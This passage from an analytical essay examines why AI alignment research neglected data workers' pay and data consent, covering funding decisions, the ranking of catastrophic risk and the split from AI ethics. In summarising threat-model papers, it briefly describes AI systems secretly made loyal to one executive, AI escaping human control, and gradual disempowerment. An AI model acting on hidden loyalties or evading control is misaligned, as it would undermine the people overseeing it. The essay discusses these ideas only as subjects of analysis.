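According to Ngo, Karnofsky dismissed MIRI's warnings for eight years, largely because few prestigious people endorsed them, and still gave most of the money to prestigious institutions after he changed his mind. In 2017 a member of his staff said MIRI's grant was kept small partly because its approach had won little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that those researchers did not yet take advanced AI seriously, so Open Philanthropy was relying on the judgement of people who had missed the problem. He argues that the money therefore shaped even what people mean by "AI alignment", which came to be the practical work on existing models that Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano favoured.

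Open Philanthropy had given its own reasons in 2017. It thought that if advanced AI came soon, a company at the forefront would matter far more than groups that only studied risk, and that safety research needed respectable careers. Ngo's readers raised other objections. One pointed out that MIRI itself had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so a larger grant might have funded that. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan began with theory and would have failed harmlessly. Another reader thought alignment research sped up AI mainly because making models more capable was easier than making them safe, regardless of who funded the work. A third, who largely agreed with Ngo, thought having one main funder was less of a problem than the conflict between that funder's agenda and that of the field's founders.

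Even if Ngo is right on every point, dividing the money differently would not have produced the missing criticism, because MIRI's mathematicians were no more likely than OpenAI's engineers to write about wages. If anything, Open Philanthropy's choice made labour more relevant to alignment, because RLHF, which Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues developed in 2017, depends on data workers, while MIRI's theorems did not. Open Philanthropy helped to build up this kind of research but did not ask about data workers in its calls.

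### Warnings to Cremer and Kemp

The best-known complaint about self-censorship comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised research on threats to humanity's survival for lacking a rigorous method and building one particular set of values into its analysis. In a later forum post about its reception, Cremer said they had written 28 versions and shown the paper to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to be sceptical. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over whether to publish.

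Some senior scholars told Cremer and her co-author in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said of these warnings, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Some people tried to stop the paper, which she attributed mostly to fear of offending funders. Others thanked the pair for saying what they would not dare to write themselves.

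Several funders replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what the paper's authors had gone through and offered to help pay for serious criticism. Another funder promised that the paper would not count against them or their institutions in his funding decisions. A third wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, said he too would like to fund critiques.

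Other readers doubted the story's importance. One found the paper poorly argued, thought this explained much of the hostility, and asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. The same reader argued that funders have a duty to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments, and that people who keep making bad ones should eventually lose their funding. Others strongly disagreed. An applicant who read this exchange would have had some reason for caution despite the funders' assurances, because a funder who dislikes a criticism can sincerely consider it a bad argument.

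The funders' replies are compatible with the scholars' fears, because applicants restrain themselves based on what they believe a funder will do, and they may be wrong. A mistaken rumour about one funder would matter little if there were many, but a researcher who thinks a single organisation controls most of the money has a strong reason to be cautious. Some critics therefore proposed splitting the large funding bodies into smaller, independent ones within three years. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* replied that such proposals treat private donors' money as if it belonged to the movement.

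Moskovitz came closest to conceding the point. In 2024, Habryka told him that the decision to drop certain subjects had made people afraid to speak. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's account of how they felt and said there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended this effect and said he would try to reduce it.

None of this testimony is about data workers or the taking of data. Cremer and Kemp criticised a method and a movement, and the people around Habryka worried about offending Moskovitz. Criticism of OpenAI's wages would offend neither the movement nor Moskovitz. Later critics rightly argued that we should expect few examples of silenced work, because people who are afraid do not publish, but the absence of examples is not evidence for the theory either. Some people who kept quiet about other matters eventually said so, often anonymously, and none of them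 seems to have mentioned a project on labour.

### Other people's money

The criticism that alignment research left out has been paid for by donors other than those who fund alignment research. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which supports research by data workers, started with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, security, and labour and the economy.

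Philanthropists are thus willing to fund work on labour, and at least some of their money has produced the research that critics wanted. But these foundations chose Gebru because of what she already cared about, just as Open Philanthropy chose people who worried about catastrophe. Humanity AI has also promised less money, about $100 million a year for all its subjects, which is a tenth of what Coefficient alone expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

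Public money provides a harder test of the funding explanation. Gnewuch and Ruas found that public bodies and nonprofits funded 51% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, while 39% named no funder. The most common public funders included the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and the British and German research councils, which do not put catastrophic risk first. Silva and Oduro found that papers on labour were rare even in AI ethics, although they should be common outside AI safety if its donors were the main obstacle. The two studies cover different years and partly different conferences, but that could hardly explain why there were so few papers on labour.

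Evidence about company funding does not distinguish between the explanations much better. Gnewuch and Ruas recorded who funded each paper and which fields it cited, but not whether it dealt with workers or consent. Among papers with company funding, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% for papers with no funding. Citations in company-funded papers were slightly more concentrated, but all three groups cited mainly computer science.

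### The rejected proposals

Grant databases show which projects a funder accepted. To find out whether Coefficient steered researchers away from labour and data, we would also need to know which projects it rejected, and it does not publish that. Most applicants to its governance call received no feedback. Its staff have pointed out that outsiders often guess wrongly why it rejected a project. It may, for example, think a project is valuable but leave it to a donor better placed to support it.

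Coefficient could settle much of this by letting an independent researcher read the rejected applications in confidence. If applicants often proposed work on raters' pay or the ownership of data, and reviewers marked it down as irrelevant to catastrophe, that would be direct evidence of steering. If almost nobody proposed such work, the cause would lie earlier, in who applied and what they expected the funder to want. Interviews with applicants could help separate these two influences, particularly if the applicants kept early drafts.

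A smaller study, which would need no confidential records, could match each of the 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy with a paper on the same topic that had only public funding. Researchers would then read both in full and compare what they report about data workers and consent.

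## Did concern about catastrophe push present harms aside?

Open Philanthropy favoured catastrophic risk in its calls for proposals because of an argument about where money and effort do the most good. Many alignment researchers accept this argument. They can agree that data workers deserve better pay and still conclude that they should work on something else.

### How the ranking works

Effective altruists compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person increases the effort, which is large when few people already work on the problem. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person can expect to do.

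If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive, about eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety. If doubling their number would remove a tenth of the risk, it would prevent 8 million expected deaths, or about 7,300 for each person added. Someone who won fair wages for ten thousand data workers would improve many lives but prevent few deaths, so a person choosing between the two by expected deaths prevented should choose AI safety.

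The 1% and the tenth are invented for the example, and the answer depends heavily on both. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected deaths would fall to 8,000 and the newcomer's share to less than one. The answer would turn negative if alignment research mainly sped up dangerous AI, as Richard Ngo fears it did. Neglectedness favours work on labour, since Silva and Oduro found only 58 papers mainly about labour and 2,182 on safety. Catastrophe still ranks first because its much larger scale outweighs this difference.

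Some researchers made preventing catastrophe a priority in their research plans. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a research agenda for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It argued that AI could pose such a risk without matching human intelligence.

Müller and Spielkamp dispute this arithmetic in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They object that multiplying even a 1% chance of catastrophe by virtually endless future generations makes it outweigh every present concern. But the example above counts only people alive today, so its conclusion does not depend on future generations.

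Their other objections apply to it more directly. The probability comes from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, not from observed frequencies. And a calculation that adds up benefits can't treat rights as absolute, because a large enough benefit can always outweigh a violation. Someone who thinks a company must not exploit a worker, whatever else it achieves, has no reason to change her mind because the benefit is larger.

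### What the ranking leaves open

In 2023 the American news programme Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark answered that extinction was not far off and that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that machines overtaking people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro quote both men to show that the safety movement ranks harm to particular groups below harm to everyone.

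Neither Hinton nor Tegmark said that surveillance or discrimination was acceptable, or that critics had the facts wrong. Hinton compared two threats, and the smaller one can still be serious. Tegmark's remark holds only if extinction happens. If it doesn't, people will go on living with surveillance and whatever power AI companies have gained in the meantime.

Ranking catastrophe above present harms is a judgment about where to spend limited effort. It has no bearing on what Sama paid its workers or whether OpenAI had a right to the text it used, so accepting it is no reason to reject the criticism. The ranking does give a researcher a reason not to spend a year studying raters' wages, but a paper that relied on paid raters can report their wages in a sentence, as Chen and colleagues did in an appendix. The ranking therefore better explains why alignment researchers did few studies of labour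 than why they left wages out of papers that already described the raters.

### The distraction argument

Critics go further and argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harm that is already happening. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leading AI scientists and company chief executives signed it. Soon afterwards the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

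Müller and Spielkamp add a commercial motive. They argue that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because focusing on it does not threaten their current business. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it escapes, profits no longer matter. Companies can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for more immediate harm. When the heads of AI companies warned of catastrophe in September 2026, ABC News also asked what they had to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

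Another version of the argument concerns colonialism. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to calling existential risk the most important risk, because doing so can attract investment to the digital economy while treating colonial injustices as collateral damage. Its example of present harm is misinformation in Kenya. The paper does not dismiss existential risk entirely, but it raises the question of whose livelihoods people have in mind when they rank it first.

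*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public discussion of risk, disagrees with the *Nature* editorial, arguing that a big enough disaster can deserve attention even if it is very unlikely. Pointing to harm today does not show that a later catastrophe is unlikely, and governments can work on both. These points answer the demand to stop talking about extinction, but not the complaint that one subject gets too much of the funding.

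The claim that concern about catastrophe is harmless to business is also doubtful, because rules to prevent catastrophe could delay products or stop companies from building some models at all. The Center for AI Safety now accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which the company would have had little reason to do if such laws did not threaten its business. A company can still prefer a debate about future models to one about its current contractors, but researchers who worry about future models do not necessarily share that motive.

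### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

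Participants in three of the groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

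As intended, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that concern about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI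 was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that concern about catastrophe pushes present harms out of the public's mind, at least for people who have just read a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Public attention to AI risk also grew sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter). The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, do not include the pay of data workers.

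More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi did not test researchers or funders. A survey participant can rate two problems ten out of ten, but a researcher has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

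Even with a limited budget, money spent on catastrophic risk displaces work on labour only if it would otherwise have gone to that work. Dustin Moskovitz's money might instead have gone to one of the other causes he supports. There is no obvious sign of displacement in the conference papers either. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, roughly a fourfold increase, while safety research grew much faster. Ethics lost some of its share at the technical conferences, but most of the growth in safety cannot have come from researchers abandoning ethics.

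### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

If alignment research left out criticism of AI companies because researchers put catastrophe first, those researchers should take up a criticism once the problem it describes looks like it could lead to catastrophe. They have done this with the concentration of power. But the danger they describe is often different from the one the AI Now Institute described, which was that a few firms already control the data, computing power and money AI depends on.

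*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms and governments to replace people. Workers then lose their wages and the power to strike. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. Humanity could lose control this way without any AI rebelling, and the paper argues that the process could end in extinction.

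In the paper's account, companies mostly respond to incentives. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and firms building AI have reason to resist some regulation to protect future profits. The paper notes that the existing debate is often about power gathering in the hands of a few people, and it adds the concern that power could pass from people to AI systems. A footnote says the paper does not intend to argue whether today's economy and institutions are just, which is the central issue for the AI Now Institute.

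*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, comes closer to accusing companies. It names the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. A chief executive could replace employees with AI systems that obey only him. He could then have those systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models might eventually run military equipment.

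Forethought's argument partly resembles the AI Now Institute's argument about the market. Forethought expects fewer organisations to compete at the frontier because training costs are rising, and compares the industry to a natural monopoly, where high initial costs and low costs per customer favour one large supplier. It also expects power to concentrate inside each company as executives restrict access to the best models.

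Forethought also argues that the danger of a coup would remain even if alignment succeeded, because developers could align a system to one person instead of to the good of society. The aligned system would then add to the danger, which supports Jessica Dai's criticism of alignment research. Forethought's remedies include audits for secret loyalties, wider access to powerful models, and military contracts with several suppliers. These would limit what an executive could do with very advanced AI, but would leave most of a company's present wealth and market share intact.

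*The MisAnthropic Statement* of 18 November 2026 is the most direct attack on a company. The Center for AI Safety organised it and published it the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement's main complaint is that Anthropic is hurrying to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company has warned that such systems might escape human control or give a few people too much power. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

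| Source | Who might hold too much power | When | What companies do wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | A few technology firms | Now | Control what AI needs, seek subsidies and fend off regulation |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI systems | Over a long transition | Follow incentives to replace people and resist regulation |
| Forethought | A few executives, politicians or officers | Once AI surpasses top experts | Could build AI loyal to one person or restrict access to it |
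| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Anthropic, or AI that escapes control | Now and in the future | Races to build dangerous AI, breaks promises and lobbies for itself |

The statement is closer to the original charge than the other two works are, because it criticises a named company for what it is already doing. But much of its complaint is about hypocrisy. Most of it would not apply to a company that had never promised to be safe, although the introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. The AI Now Institute would object to concentrated power even if every firm kept its promises.

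The list of signatories is also evidence against the idea that money or loyalty keeps the whole field quiet. Geoffrey Irving signed even though he is chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Stephen Casper, whose survey of RLHF had left the question of data workers' pay to governments and industry, and David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also signed. Tegmark signed too, so ranking extinction first did not stop him from criticising a company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

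The critics may deserve little credit for this. Kulveit and his co-authors cite economists when they discuss the concentration of power, and the idea that AI could take control from humanity has long been part of the field. Alignment researchers may have arrived at the critics' charge by extending an old worry of their own.

### Why labour and data found no such route

Several people who signed the statement care a great deal about training data. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, which represents American writers. Ed Newton-Rex left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work and founded Fairly Trained. The novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig also signed. But the statement doesn't mention training data or the people who label it.

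The coalition's breadth probably contributed to this. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the coalition included safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". Many of them might have refused to sign a demand that companies pay for training data. A short text that unites such people around one danger will omit many other issues, regardless of what its organisers think about wages.

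Power is also easier than low wages to present as a growing threat. Each more capable model could give its owner more control over money, information and weapons, and that control might eventually become impossible to reverse. The problem of low wages does not grow with a model's ability in the same way. A company could build a system far more intelligent than people while paying its raters the same as before, or replace them all with other models.

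These harms also affect different people. If a chief executive seized control of a country, researchers in San Francisco would suffer along with everyone else, but few of them will ever label descriptions of abuse for $2 an hour. A seizure of power may therefore feel more urgent to them than the labelers' working conditions, although we have no evidence that this affected what they chose to study.

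Critics could try to connect labour and data to catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations might erode democracy, that weak democracies would struggle to cooperate, and that uncooperative countries could not deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse as plausible as misaligned AI, but they admit that their broader claim, that longtermists neglect such complicated causal chains, needs empirical research. To apply the argument to Kenyan data workers, critics would have to show that poor treatment in one industry noticeably weakens a country's institutions, which seems hard.

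The idea that catastrophe could be gradual might seem to connect it more directly to present harms, since underpaid work and uncompensated data could be among the small harms that add up to disaster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, examines Kulveit's paper and an account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that both combine a slow loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI.

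*Gradual Disempowerment* touches on both subjects without taking this approach. It predicts that unions will lose leverage when employers can use AI instead of workers, but it lists minimum wages and safety standards among the rules that make human workers more expensive than AI. Its example of a culture that flourishes while losing influence is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is thriving while modern states leave them on the margins. Couldry and Mejias see companies continuing colonial patterns today, whereas Kulveit and colleagues use the situation of colonised peoples to illustrate what might happen to everyone.

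Forethought's proposals have a similar limit. Forethought wants auditors to inspect training data for signs that somebody has given a model a secret loyalty. An auditor with that access could also find out whose writing the company had used, but the audit would not cover whether those writers had agreed to this.

Labour and data matter to research on catastrophe only because careless ratings or tampered data may produce a dangerous model. This gives researchers a reason to check the data, but not to ask for fair wages or consent.

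### Who enters the field

The explanation fits the different treatment of power and wages well, but it fits the published papers less well because so few of them are mainly about catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of the safety papers they counted described no harm in the abstract. Most of the safety researchers did not argue in print that extinction mattered more than wages.

A researcher's papers may not show her motive for doing the work. Suppose a student takes up alignment because she fears that AI will escape human control, then spends three years studying how a model stores facts. Her papers may mention neither extinction nor data workers, and readers could not tell her from a colleague who simply enjoys the mathematics. Ranking catastrophe above present harms influenced her choice of field, but her later choices depended more on what her supervisor knew and what conferences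 would accept.

Many researchers who write safety papers may never have ranked catastrophe above present harms, since most have no visible tie to the AI safety community. Yet their papers do not appear to have made up for the lack of attention to labour. People who rank catastrophe first may have chosen the field's early topics, which others then adopted for ordinary academic reasons. If so, that priority could influence papers by researchers who do not share it, but its influence would be hard to separate from that of technical habits.

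Work on labour was rare even in AI ethics, where few people put extinction first. This is also evidence against treating the priority given to extinction as the main cause. The evidence on power fits that explanation better, since alignment researchers wrote about power when they saw a danger to humanity. Much of that writing appeared in long reports and public statements, which a count of conference papers would miss.

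The ranking probably made the most difference to people who wanted above all to do good and had not yet chosen a problem to work on. A computer scientist who lost interest in extinction risk might move to robotics. Without the ranking, someone who came to AI safety by comparing causes might have chosen global poverty, animal welfare or, conceivably, the treatment of data workers. Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers which of these they would otherwise have chosen.

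## Did the split from AI ethics keep the criticism out?

Many critics of AI companies' labour and data practices belong to the AI ethics community. If alignment researchers seldom work with these critics, read them or trust them, the criticism may not reach the people who could act on it, whatever those people think about extinction. The split would then be a cause of the neglect, and more contact between the communities should reduce it.

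### Who works with whom

Co-authorship is one measure of the split. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

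Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total it matched from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. There were 2,874 purely safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 purely ethics papers (a score of 0) and 609 mixed papers (anything in between). They scored authors in the same way, using all their papers, and studied the collaborations of the 4,564 who had written at least two.

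Of the collaborations studied, 83.1% stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. Network researchers call this tendency to associate with similar people homophily. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara study safety and have all written papers with one another. Dev, Eva and Finn have done the same in ethics, and Cara has also written a paper with Dev. Six of the seven pairs of co-authors belong to the same camp, so homophily is 86%.

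Researchers can test whether such a figure could be due to chance by shuffling the labels. They leave the collaborations as they are and assign the three safety labels and three ethics labels at random. There are 20 ways to do this, and on average 40% of the collaborating pairs end up in the same camp. Only two ways reach 86%, the original and the one with every label swapped, so chance would produce the result one time in ten. That is too often to prove much about six people. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels of their much larger network 1,000 times and found that chance hardly ever produced a figure as high as theirs.

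However, the labels in this test come from the same papers as the collaborations. When Ana and Ben write a safety paper together, the paper connects them and moves both their scores towards safety. This builds in some homophily that the shuffled networks don't have, so the comparison exaggerates the split.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which cannot be right. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have co-written one with someone who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Collaborations across the divide can exist only if mixed authors, who have written both kinds of paper, are counted in one camp or the other. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) also fit the overall figure only if there is no third group, yet 51%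 of the 4,564 authors were mixed.

Half of them did not necessarily know both communities well, because a single keyword could make an author mixed. An ethics researcher who once wrote about "explainability", which was on the safety list, would qualify. The study probably overstates both how separate the camps are and how many people move between them.

Its other well-known result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, though the detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. Almost all of this dependence on a few people is therefore a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else.

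The figures for distance are also mixed. Such chains connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp, and only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

The keywords also limit what the study can show about the three charges, a problem it shares with other counts. The critics' terms "digital colonialism", "data exploitation", "labor rights" and "power asymmetry" are all on the ethics list, so no paper that used them could count as purely safety, even if its authors belonged firmly to the AI safety community. For example, a paper that discussed raters' "labor rights" and "human feedback", a safety keyword, would score 0.5 and count as mixed.

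### Who reads whom

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that researchers can read each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for signs of such reading in 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. They took the ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and the safety papers from an earlier collection, to which they added work by individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

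A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far the paper brought the concerns of both fields together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high and used the two scores to distinguish four forms of engagement.

| Form | Discusses the other field's positions | Brings both fields' concerns together | Papers |
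|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |

Disengagement covers 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores cannot show that anyone refused. A researcher who improves how a model handles noisy data, or tests a hiring tool for bias, may have no reason to mention the other field. The borders between the forms are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed with the scoring model only moderately until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores.

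The simpler count of references is more informative. About 40% of the safety papers referred to AI ethics at least once, while 25% of the ethics papers referred to AI safety. Of the 59 bridging papers, 38 came from the safety collection. Safety researchers therefore knew of AI ethics, though they usually mentioned it only in passing.

But closer contact with AI ethics would mainly have taught alignment researchers about bias, and little about data workers. One of the study's authors tagged every paper in both collections with up to three risks, based on its title and abstract. Bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, corporate influence over regulation 75 times, mass data collection 74 times, and copyright violation and the abuse of data workers 16 times each. Working conditions came up 59 times as a subject that researchers proposed to study, which is still few among thousands of papers.

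The 163 papers that were not disengaged offer some support for the split as a cause. A language model recorded which risks each paper discussed at length. About six discussed labour exploitation, and five of those were confrontational. About 25 discussed the concentration of power, and these were spread fairly evenly over the three forms. Alignment researchers who came across the labour criticism in this literature therefore usually found it in papers that rejected their field, whereas they could read about power in papers that took their concerns seriously. Six papers are too few to prove that this put anyone off, but alignment researchers did take up power and leave labour mostly alone, which fits the pattern.

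### How newcomers learn the field

Much of the AI safety community's reading and teaching takes place outside conferences. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, described this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and the risk of extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

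Ahmed and her colleagues examined four activities that hold the community together. Web forums and career advice bring people in, forecasts of AI progress suggest how much time is left, research papers set out the problems, and prize competitions reward people for working on them. They describe a computer science student who worries about the ethics of her future work. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading papers from the forums in her spare time.

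This student started with a general interest in ethics and could have become interested in data workers. The reading groups and forums, like fellowships and grants, could draw her to other problems without anyone criticising AI ethics in front of her. Ahmed and her colleagues did not study the AI ethics community in the same depth, so we can't tell from their work whether that community is any more open. An ethics student may likewise go from a reading group to a conference without meeting anyone who works on loss of control.

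Recruitment can reinforce the pattern. *now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a forum post about expanding AI safety, describes a popular argument that a newcomer who brings in "two other people like me" has doubled their impact. The post objects that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. People who recruit others like themselves are also unlikely to add subjects the group has missed.

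Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the community also grew apart from universities. Transformer is a publication about AI, and the article discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. For years, most academics considered alignment a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their wariness to how people react when someone tries to convert them to a religion. Safety researchers thought universities were too slow. Conferences take at least about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that three months in advanced AI was like three years elsewhere.

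They therefore built their own training programmes and published much of their work on forums. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective than its parent site, LessWrong. Even professional alignment researchers have to win the trust of existing members by posting good work on LessWrong before they can join. David Krueger, an academic, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

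Transformer's sources mostly worry about weak scrutiny and duplicated effort. Researchers in language processing, for example, complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. But these complaints come from other computer scientists, whose conferences also publish very little about labour. If the AI safety community had stayed closer to computer science departments, its papers might have been more rigorous without saying anything more about wages. Its members would have needed contact with sociologists, lawyers or data workers to encounter the labour criticism regularly.

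Insularity also explains less as the field grows, because many authors have no visible tie to the community and may not have learned their priorities from its forums. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and it now rejects most applicants. Many of those it rejects presumably learn the subject elsewhere.

### The quarrel

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some of the strongest criticism of the letter came from researchers who also worked on AI's harm to society. They argued that it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write that the exchange drew wide attention to tensions that had existed for several years between "two overlapping communities".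 Roytburg and Miller, by contrast, cite support for the same letter as evidence that the communities have something in common.

The harshest attack came a year later in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), where Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes persist in the movement to build such AI. They write that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

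The paper combines a claim about where the ideas came from with one of the three charges against the companies, the concentration of power. The charge does not depend on the history, because OpenAI could have too much power even if none of its founders had heard of transhumanism. An idea with an ugly origin can also still be true. But a safety researcher who feels accused of eugenics may reject the whole paper, including the part about power. Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for defined tasks, because engineers can develop safety procedures for those. Many people who fear losing control of AI would find that proposal attractive if someone else had made it.

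Safety researchers seldom returned the criticism, at least in their papers. Of the 32 confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, about 26 came from AI ethics and six from AI safety. One of the ethics papers dismissed warnings about advanced AI as "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". The safety papers included a philosophical rebuttal of the claim that language models cannot have beliefs, and an argument that machines need to be stable and safe, not fully ethical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that much of the dispute is about how capable AI can become, and less of it is about moral values. They also warn that papers may not reflect what people write on social media and forums.

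Another reply, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. This has some force against general appeals to fairness, but a demand to pay raters a stated minimum wage is specific, although someone who signs contracts, not an engineer, has to carry it out.

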